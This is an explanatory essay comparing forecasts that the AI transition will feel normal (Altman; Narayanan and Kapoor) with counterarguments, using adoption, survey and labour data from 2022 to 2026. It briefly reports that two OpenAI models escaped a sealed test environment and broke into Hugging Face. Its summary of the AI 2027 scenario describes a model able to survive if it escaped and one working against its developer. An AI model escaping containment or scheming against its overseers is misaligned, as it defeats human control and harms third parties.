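# How Society Has Experienced the Spread of AI, 2022–2026

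## What spread between 2022 and 2026, and what "normal" can mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. Laboratories and a few specialist products had used it for some years before most people encountered it. The general public first got easy access on 30 November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI put the chatbot ChatGPT on the web in what it called a free research preview (OpenAI, 2022). Four years later, more than a billion people use AI.

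Some heads of AI companies and some researchers forecast that the transition to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, will feel gradual, manageable or ordinary to the people who live through it. Such a forecast is a normalcy prediction. The transition itself remains a prediction, and the years since 2022 are the nearest thing to a test of how it will feel. They are only a partial test because people have so far lived only with weaker systems.

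### What reached the public

According to an account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced, some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The company's president reported that it reached a million users within five days of launch.

The chatbots then got better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models. These models work through intermediate steps before they reply, and developers train them on problems with checkable answers. Willison (2025), in his review of 2025, called reasoning a signature feature of models from nearly every major laboratory.

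Meanwhile, companies added AI to software that people already used. In November 2023, Microsoft began selling large companies Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel and its other office programs. In May 2024, Google began showing American users AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results, so people could use generative AI without choosing to. People also turned to chatbots for some searches. In November 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users and handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* noted that the company did not explain how it made the comparison.

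Next came agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, running commands, reading the results and correcting itself along the way. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, introduced Claude Code, an agent for programmers, in February 2025. At first, Willison had to correct it too often for it to save him time. That changed in November 2025 with two new models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes both as incremental improvements, but with them coding agents went from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. Small improvements in the models abruptly changed what he could do with them, so it is hard to describe these years as simply gradual or simply sudden.

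In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which could reach a goal through persistence if the user gave it suitable tools. US export controls took it off the market after three days, and it returned on 1 July. By the autumn another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had spent twelve hours playtesting and rebalancing a strategy game that Willison had found dull. He called the result deeply entertaining in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). He is an expert and an enthusiast, so his account shows when the tools could do such things but is a poor guide to what most people did with them.

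Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, advanced furthest in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its Claude model, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur.

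Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050, and a group of forecasters with strong records had put the chance of any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. Williams leaves open whether the proof is a sign of approaching superintelligence or of an ability limited to mathematics and code, in models that might still struggle to plan a wedding. Either way, it probably changed little in an ordinary user's week.

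### Words for measuring the spread

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all in a given period. In a monthly adoption figure, someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs an agent all day. Intensity of use measures how often adopters use the technology, and for how much of their work or day. Diffusion is the slow process by which a technology spreads and organisations rearrange themselves around it. Even if a firm buys every employee a chatbot in an afternoon, it can take years to change who does what.

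AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually calculate it by listing the tasks in a job and rating each one. A high score does not show whether people in the job use AI, or whether their employers will want fewer or more of them.

Large gains on particular tasks can produce only a small gain in an economy's labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, but describes the evidence for whole economies as early and mixed. If AI cuts the time for certain tasks by a fifth, and those tasks fill a twentieth of all working hours, the economy saves one hour in a hundred. Output per hour then rises by about 1%, but only if workers fill the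 saved hours with work as productive as the rest.

Felt impact, finally, is what people themselves say AI has changed in their lives, as distinct from what economic statistics show.

### Four claims inside "it will feel normal"

Someone who predicts that the transition will feel normal may mean that change will be slow, so that each year looks much like the one before. They may mean that employment, pay and output for the country as a whole will stay close to their earlier paths. Or they may expect fast, large change, but think people will adapt, make it part of their routines and stop noticing it. People who make this prediction often also assume, usually without saying so, that the effects are evenly spread, so that the typical person's experience represents everyone's.

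An invented town shows how these can differ. It has 100 working adults, each earning $50,000 a year. Over the next year, 98 of them notice nothing unusual and get a 2% rise. The other two, a translator and an illustrator, lose their careers to AI and take other jobs at $25,000. Average earnings rise almost 1%, to $50,480, and employment stays at 100. If a pollster asks everyone whether AI has changed their life, 98 say no.

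The average effect in this town is small, but the effects are very unevenly spread. We don't know how quickly they happened, since the two careers might have ended in a single spring or declined month by month. We also don't know how far people have adapted, because the 98 may have different reasons for answering no. Some have had nothing to do with AI, while others may rely on it every day and no longer think about it.

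A large change in one group may not show up in overall figures. Stanford HAI reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from 2024, while large-scale job losses have not appeared in overall employment data. The fall may have causes besides AI.

Adaptation is easier to see in one person. Willison wrote in November 2026 that the abilities that had seemed to him a turning point in June were now the baseline he expected from a frontier model. In the same essay he said that his trade had "transformed beyond recognition" within a year. People can get used to a change and still know that it happened, so signs of adaptation are weak evidence that they would call the experience normal.

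### Which evidence bears on which claim

To test whether change is slow, researchers need the same measurement at several dates, and they have to decide what to time. Change in this period looks very fast when measured by model releases and slow when measured by changes in how firms organise work.

National statistics on employment, pay and output are suited to checking claims about averages. Checking claims about even spread requires records that follow individuals or small groups, such as payroll data broken down by age and occupation. An ordinary survey may be too small. A pollster who picks ten people at random from the invented town will miss both the translator and the illustrator about four times in five.

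Adaptation is the hardest to test because people who have stopped noticing a change cannot report it. A survey of felt impact alone cannot distinguish them from people AI has not affected. Researchers would do better to follow the same people over time and compare their answers with time diaries or usage logs. If use rises while reported change stays flat, that suggests adaptation.

These kinds of evidence can disagree without any of them being wrong. Payroll records show precisely whom a firm paid and when, but not why a job ended. They usually leave out the self-employed, such as a freelance translator who has lost income, and they don't include graduates whom no firm hired. This last gap is serious because Stanford HAI finds that the effects on work are concentrated in hiring and among the youngest workers in exposed occupations.

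Self-reports cover freelancers and unsuccessful applicants, and they let people give their reasons. But people may be mistaken. A worker may blame AI for a dismissal that the employer made to cut costs, and someone who uses AI summaries in a search engine may sincerely say that they never use AI.

Economic output figures mostly count what people pay for, and most generative AI tools are free or nearly free. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 the American consumer surplus from these tools, roughly the difference between what they are worth to users and what users pay, was $172 billion a year. Most of that value is not included in measured output, so AI can help people every day while growth figures barely move.

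### Who answers the surveys

Much of the evidence on AI adoption and how people feel its effects comes from surveys, whose quality depends heavily on how pollsters find respondents. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. American pollsters often randomly choose households from the postal service's address list and invite them to join a panel that answers questions online. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, through advertisements or websites that reward them for filling in questionnaires.

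Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) reports a test that the American polling organisation ran in the summer of 2021. Pew asked 29,937 US adults the same questions through three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, then compared the answers with official figures on 28 matters such as health, work and voting. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of questions, the probability-based panels were off by 3.6 points and the opt-in samples by 11.2.

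Pew traced much of the trouble to respondents who make little effort and tend to answer yes to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, as did 15% of adults under 30. On the probability panels, the share was 1% to 2%. Because "Have you used AI in the past week?" is a yes-or-no question, an opt-in poll could easily overstate AI use among the young, the group in which the early effects on work seem to show. *The Accuracy of Measurements*, an academic comparison covering 40 benchmark variables, also found opt-in internet panels least accurate and probability samples most accurate.

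Probability-based samples can still be inaccurate. Researchers know the chance that they will pick a given address, but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part. In Pew's test, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who join panels are also more likely to vote. On that one question, the opt-in samples did better. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) argues that random selection is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. Enns and Marshall disclose that they work for a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample. Their warning has some force for questions about AI, because there is no official count of AI users to check a poll against, as there is for votes.

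Most of the good data, including Pew's comparison, come from the United States, which is not typical. It leads the world in private AI investment, yet Stanford HAI ranks it 24th in adoption of generative AI, well behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. American calm might partly reflect lighter use. American employers can also dismiss staff more easily than most European ones, so a shock that shows up quickly in American payrolls might appear in Germany years later, or only as slower hiring. Poorer countries are even harder to judge from American records. If a company in Ohio replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the people who lose their jobs won't appear in American payroll data or polls.

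## Two cases for expecting a gradual transition

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has forecast since early 2024 that far more capable AI will arrive without much upheaval in people's daily lives. He expects an enormous change that people will get used to as it happens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AI will transform society slowly, over decades, as electricity did.

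### What Altman forecast in 2024 and 2025

In February 2023, Altman wrote on OpenAI's blog that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm" to the world, and that society would do better to adjust to powerful AI in small steps. In January 2024, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted that the change would be gradual. VentureBeat reported his view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was fairly close but would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman said the world would panic for two weeks and then go back to human concerns.

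Late in 2024, Altman imagined people remarking five years later that the AGI moment "came and went" with little social change, Windows Central reported. It is odd to expect a system that can do most paid work to have little effect on jobs, but Altman defended the idea by pointing to the Turing test. A machine passes the test if a person exchanging typed messages with it can't tell it from a human. Researchers had treated the test as a landmark for decades, yet life carried on when chatbots could pass it.

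In an interview on 4 December 2024, published by The New York Times as *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), Altman gave inertia as another reason to expect a gradual transition. He expected the economic disruption to take longer than people thought, with perhaps little change for the first couple of years and perhaps a great deal after that. He also expected a long stretch of further progress between AGI and superintelligence, and thought many of the safety concerns belonged to that period. The fullest written report of the interview is Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*.

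This forecast fits both steady, moderate change and two quiet years followed by an upheaval. Altman did not say when the "first couple of years" begin. If they began in 2025, any upheaval would come in 2027 or later, so a calm 2026 is not evidence for or against one. Heath also pointed out that OpenAI had a commercial interest in a modest definition of AGI, because its contract with Microsoft let it stop sharing profits once it declared that AGI had arrived.

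Altman put the forecast in writing in February 2025, in the essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that the world "will not change all at once; it never does", and that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. He compared AI with the transistor, which has spread into almost every part of the economy without people thinking much about it. But he also asked readers to imagine a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, and then a million of them, in every field of knowledge work. He expected the long-run changes to be huge and impossible to ignore.

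### How wonders become routine

Altman makes the case most fully in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Altman wrote that the takeoff had already begun and that life was much less strange than one might have expected.

His explanation starts with how quickly people's expectations rise. When AI does something new, people are amazed, but very soon they ask why it can't do the next thing. After marvelling at a well-written paragraph, they wonder when AI will write a good novel, and after marvelling at a small program, they wonder when it will create a whole company. They come to see the old ability as the least they will accept, as Willison did within a few months in 2026.

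Altman adds that exponential growth always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every year and stands at 100 today. Five years ago it stood at about 3, so it has gained 97 since then. Five years from now it will stand at 3,200, a gain of 3,100. The same calculation in 2035 would give the same proportions.

The arithmetic shows that no date on such a curve looks special to the people living at that date, but not that they will cope. Coping would require people to adapt as fast as the curve climbs, and Altman cites history as evidence that they can. People found new work after the industrial revolution, and they coped well with the years from 2020 to 2025. He also expects much of what people care about to stay the same. He thinks they will still love their families, swim in lakes, and care about what other people do in a way that they don't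 care about machines. He concluded that living through the transition would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

### "In the singularity"

On 25 July 2026 Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, had pictured the singularity as an unmistakable break. Altman's version begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so almost any new ability could be taken as a sign of it.

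In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney rejected the claim. They used the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires machines that exceed human intelligence and improve themselves. They argued that today's models do neither. A model's internal values are fixed once training ends, so the one that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. They also argued that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale on which one could overtake the other.

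Riemer and Peter's point about fixed values does not quite address what Altman had written. In 2025 he acknowledged that no AI system was rewriting its own code unaided, and called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement. Riemer and Peter accept that models help to improve parts of the systems around them, but stress that people start and run every such process. The two sides disagree about how much human involvement the word "singularity" allows, and settling that would do little to show how daily life will feel.

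The word "singularity" is also a poor guide to dates. According to Altman, the world was past the "event horizon" in June 2025 and in the singularity in July 2026. But in a 6 December 2026 podcast, he said it was "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

In that December interview he also sounded less sure that the transition would be manageable. He asked how people were supposed to live through it and what their days would be like. He now wanted limits on how far and how fast AI could improve itself, which he called a regretful conclusion for a natural accelerationist. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as not highly confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. The mild outcome therefore depends partly on limits that nobody has yet agreed on.

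### Altman's concessions and record

Altman has acknowledged that the transition may be hard for some people. In Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he told an audience that he worried about whether society could adapt quickly enough. In *The Gentle Singularity* he counted "whole classes of jobs going away" among the very hard parts, though he expected the world to grow rich enough to consider policies it could not afford before. In *Three Observations* he expected AGI's effects to be uneven and warned that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong.

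Fortune (2026) reported that Altman returned to that balance in March 2026. He said it shifts if people in many jobs can't outwork a computer chip, and he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. OpenAI went further than Altman had in 2025, acknowledging that AI could disrupt entire industries faster than society can adapt, according to *The Only Thing We Have to Fear Is AI Itself*, an account of the company's policy proposals. Altman's forecast makes most sense as a claim about the majority, since people whose occupations disappear would hardly call the experience manageable.

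His predictions about when technologies would arrive have held up well. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, and that year's mathematical proofs supported his prediction. He also said that coding would never be the same after the agents of 2025, and those agents became reliable that November. It is too early to judge his prediction that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

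Altman has been less accurate about how society would respond. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected disruption soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and that it had not come. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes his explanation: "The economy just has so much inertia." He said that people keep buying from the same companies, and that he had caught himself still sorting his email by hand despite having a better way to do it. He was grateful for the inertia because he thought it would make the transition "smoother and slower". This view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than his earlier one was.

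### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. That September they added a guide in their newsletter of the same name to clear up misunderstandings. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects, so by "normal" they don't mean dull or harmless. They also admit that some effects, such as the popularity of AI companions, have already surprised nearly everyone. A year later, the journalist Derek Thompson still treated their thesis as the fundamental question in the AI debate in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

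Their central claim is about the long chain of events between a better model and a changed society. AI helps or harms people when someone uses it, and several things have to happen before that. Narayanan laid out these stages in slides for a talk at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
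| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals start to use the products | People making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

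Invention can move much faster than the steps that follow it. A language model that passes the bar exam is a striking invention, but legal work involves more than answering exam questions, and a product that sometimes makes up cases is of limited use in court. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the gap between capability and reliability, and in February 2026 they published a paper on how to measure it in AI agents.

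People then need time to learn what a tool is good for. Narayanan noted that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. From this he estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves a quarter of the time in the hours when people use it. In their guide, he and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion" and give a starker example. ChatGPT users got access to OpenAI's "thinking" models almost at once, but nearly a year after the public release, fewer than 1% used them on any given day.

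Adaptation is slowest, and their model for it is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory drove its machines through belts from a central shaft, so the machines had to stand where the shaft ran. Owners who only swapped the steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that the motors brought gains only after owners redesigned the factory. With a small motor on each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this meant new layouts, new buildings and new routines for the staff. An IMF magazine article (2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam also came slowly, arriving after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

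Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns will further slow the spread of AI in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, because regulation, professional codes and the risk of lawsuits hold it back. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Institutions can take even longer to change. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain.

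Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan argued that AI developers have used up what models can learn from the internet, so models must now learn from doing real tasks. But people allow that only once the systems are fairly safe, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades. He used radiology to warn against predicting what will happen to a job from what a machine can do. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists at once. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan could not explain that growth by any skill at which radiologists beat AI.

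Even where AI speeds up work, the public may not benefit. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can draft twice as fast, each side can answer the other with twice as many documents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of arms race in law and in scientific research. They made the argument for law with Justin Curl in a February 2026 essay, *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*.

Narayanan and Kapoor give good historical evidence of how long reorganisation took, but in each case people did the reorganising. They also say that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they think society should keep many of the limits on AI outside the AI systems. If governments and firms chose to remove those limits, AI could spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if the two are right about how it spreads.

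### Why they reject the usual idea of superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that human ability grows with tools and knowledge, whereas the usual picture of AI surpassing humans treats it as fixed by biology. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they forecast elections and treat diseases far better. Because AI is another tool, they think AI working alone should be compared with trained people using AI, and each advance in AI can improve both.

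They also think that most tasks have limits that more intelligence won't remove. Chess is limited by computation, so a machine that can search far more positions beats every human. Narayanan contrasted chess with writing, where he sees an intrinsic limit to how good the work can get, and with medical research, which is limited by what people know so far. They suggest that forecasting has an "irreducible error", because available data can't predict everything about the future, and that expert teams with simple software already come close to this limit.

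The argument then depends on how many tasks are like chess. Mathematics may be one, since computers can check proofs, and that could be why AI advanced so far there in 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly.

They say much the same of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They argue that a system that redesigns itself would still have to satisfy regulators, win over customers and wait for slow experiments. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". They also don't claim to describe every stage of AI, and say they do not know what comes after a world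 with AI much more advanced than today's.

### Where the two cases part

Of the four claims inside "it will feel normal", Altman relies on adaptation, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slowness. Altman thinks a vast change will feel mild, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI adoption "feels like a tsunami" even though the underlying change is slow.

They explain why AI feels like a tsunami by comparing it with the early internet. In the 1990s a family might hear about the internet, balk at the price of a computer, try it at a friend's house and buy a slow connection a few years later, so they had time to get used to it. When a company adds a new ability to a chatbot, hundreds of millions of people have it the same day. Each has to decide whether to use it, while others warn that people who don't will fall behind. Most people usually decide not to, but the pressure to decide feels like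 rapid change.

The two cases imply different survey results. If Altman is right, people should come to depend heavily on AI and report little upheaval. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people should feel hurried while their working day changes only a little. A sudden jump in national productivity would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case but not necessarily Altman's, while a widespread sense of crisis would weaken Altman's case but might not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's.

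Narayanan and Altman differ about jobs mainly on timing. Narayanan told his audience that over a few decades the internet had "decimated" some professions while helping people in the vast majority of jobs. He expects AI to have a similar effect, with most people eventually specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. Altman thinks "whole classes of jobs" could disappear while the world grows rich very quickly.

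### Claims that can be checked

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as a way of understanding how technology affects society, and say it may look almost tautological to people who share it. Nobody can directly test a claim that is almost tautological, and Altman's "manageable" is just as vague. The table therefore lists narrower claims that each of them has made, or that follow closely from what they wrote.

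| Who | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Little changes in the first years after AGI, and then perhaps a lot | Large disruption early on; calm is no test |
| Altman | AI finds novel insights in 2026 | Nothing now: it came true in mathematics |
| Altman | Robots may do real-world tasks in 2027 | No such robots in ordinary use by the end of 2027 |
| Altman | People quickly get used to each new ability | Regular users who still report upheaval after several years |
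| Altman | Classes of jobs disappear while the world grows much richer | Occupations that collapse while output stays on its old path |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2027 looks much like 2025 | A clear break in employment, output or working practice by the end of 2027 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Deep use lags far behind access, and full effects take decades | Firms that reorganise around AI across most industries within a few years |
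| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous | Hospitals that hand over diagnosis as fast as software firms hand over coding |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No threshold of capability brings sudden effects | A jump across many industries soon after a particular model appears |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI does not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events | AI that repeatedly beats expert teams equipped with simple software |
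| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI does not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Controlled trials in which it does |

The forecasting claim is the easiest to settle, because forecasters can state their odds before an election and check them against the result. The persuasion claim covers only getting people to act against their own interests, so a trial would have to measure what people did, not just whether a chatbot changed their opinion about a tax. Researchers would also struggle to run such a trial ethically, because participants would harm themselves if the persuasion worked.

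## The case that early calm is misleading

People who distrust the normalcy prediction often agree that life has changed little for most people since 2022, but they dispute what follows from that. According to the unevenness argument, averages can stay steady while particular groups suffer sudden losses, so "society adapted" describes only the people who avoided those losses. According to the threshold argument, life stays calm only until AI can do whole jobs rather than parts of them, so we would see a calm period even shortly before a sudden disruption. The same writers often use both arguments, but the first concerns losses that should already appear in detailed records, while the second concerns the future.

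### Who has adapted

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that after some initial shock "most of us are pretty used to" living with digital intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this the same month in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025). He thought the claim was clearly false of Americans or of humanity, and probably false even of Altman's readers. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI for a living, and even he had not found time to work out all that the newest models could do. He thinks busy people take the easiest benefits, stop noticing them, and tell themselves they are used to AI so that they can get on with the day.

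He also objected to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He wrote that nobody adapts to decapitation, or to losing the means to survive or compete. An observer who looks only at the people who came through a change will always find that people adapt.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about which workers AI will affect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), based on an interview that the American news site published that May, reports his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Averages might hide job losses among entry-level workers, but 10% unemployment would be obvious without detailed payroll records.

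In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and three other economists published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* through a research institute that Anthropic runs. Their model shows how much an average can hide. It treats every job as a bundle of tasks that AI may take over, speed up or leave alone, and it divides American workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, about 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. Everyone else, from electricians to builders, does work that AI does not directly affect in the model. Knowledge workers who lose their jobs mostly have to find work in the other group, which takes time.

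The economists ran the model to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. The table shows GDP and wages relative to an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Knowledge jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
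| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by almost a tenth while pay falls for most of the workforce. The result depends on how fast wages move. When Korinek and colleagues let wages adjust immediately, unemployment in that scenario is 3.1%, below the 3.8% they treat as normal, and the average wage is 1.6% higher than without AI, but knowledge workers earn 42% less. Someone who watched only unemployment and the average wage would see a slightly better labour market than usual.

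Korinek and colleagues offer this as an illustration of what could happen and attach no probabilities to it. The model is also too coarse to show the losses that Amodei warned about. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, so it cannot distinguish a junior analyst from a partner, and a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. In its public account of the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

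### Parts of jobs and whole jobs

When AI takes over part of a job, the worker can spend more time on the rest. Amodei himself said in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their day. The threshold argument is that this stops working when AI can also do the last 10% and any new task that might replace it.

Mowshowitz illustrated the point with chess. After machines overtook humans, a human and a machine together could still beat a machine alone for a while, but eventually the human added nothing. He thinks medical diagnosis is going the same way, and that doctors may already make results worse when they overrule the AI.

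*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay arguing against Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the history in more detail. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 Levy predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. He then promoted "centaur" chess, played by teams of a person and a computer, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams were stronger than the best computer alone. The essay estimates that the human had stopped contributing by about 2013.

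On those dates, the useful partnership between people and chess programs lasted about sixteen years after Deep Blue's win. The human role disappeared, but slowly enough that a champion could argue about it for two decades. Chess is therefore good evidence that a partnership with AI can end, but not that it ends abruptly.

The essay accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed, including that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first". It says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and is weak evidence about AI itself. People judge what is possible by the largest change they have seen, like the man described by the Roman poet Lucretius who takes a small river for a mighty one because he has never seen a larger. Earlier machines helped people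 to act on the world with their minds, whereas AI does some of the thinking. The essay concludes that turning human thought into a commodity is "normal until it isn't".

Mowshowitz, who called the quiet of mid-2025 the "calm before the storm", had a different explanation for it. He thought there were so few AI scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and so few huge gains in productivity, mostly because "People Don't Do Things" and don't know what is possible. Anthropic's researchers later found, similarly, that people used AI for only a fraction of what it could do, according to *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026).

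Narayanan and Kapoor expect this gap to close only as fast as organisations change, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it represents changes yet to come, many of them already certain. They disagree about whether people will always have to learn what AI can do before it has large effects, or whether more capable AI will need less and less of their help.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the slowest users don't matter much because the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without a regulator's approval. The group also disputes the evidence on medicine, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of 12% was for doctors who asked a chatbot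 for help with a diagnosis. The questions are worded so differently that each side can cite a survey that supports its view.

The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will improve continuously, but expects progress to become very fast. As an analogy, its members write that Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody would want to ski down it.

### What the public would see

The group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. People in the story notice the change late, partly because OpenBrain does not release its best models.

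"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which, by late 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, the stock market has risen 30% in a year and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Most people accept that AI is "the next big thing" but disagree about how big. In January 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has a model that could perhaps survive on its own if it escaped, and decides not to release it. By March it has an AI that writes code better than any human, but the public can't use anything like it until July, when the company releases a cheaper version and announces that it has reached AGI. Hiring of new programmers nearly stops. A quarter of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. Sceptics still point to things the model can't do.

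In this story, a whistleblower tells The New York Times in October 2027 that a newer model may be working against the company. By then that model does AI research better than any human, and AI that outperforms every human at every mental task is two months away. The calm first half of 2027 gives almost no indication of how close superintelligence is.

Three forecasters behind the story have since pushed back their dates. In November 2025 they published an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses the term "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt and work unsupervised at least as well as the best humans, at lower cost. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, but would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade, because AI could then move to new tasks as easily as displaced workers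 could. The three forecasters' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their estimates when they published the story.

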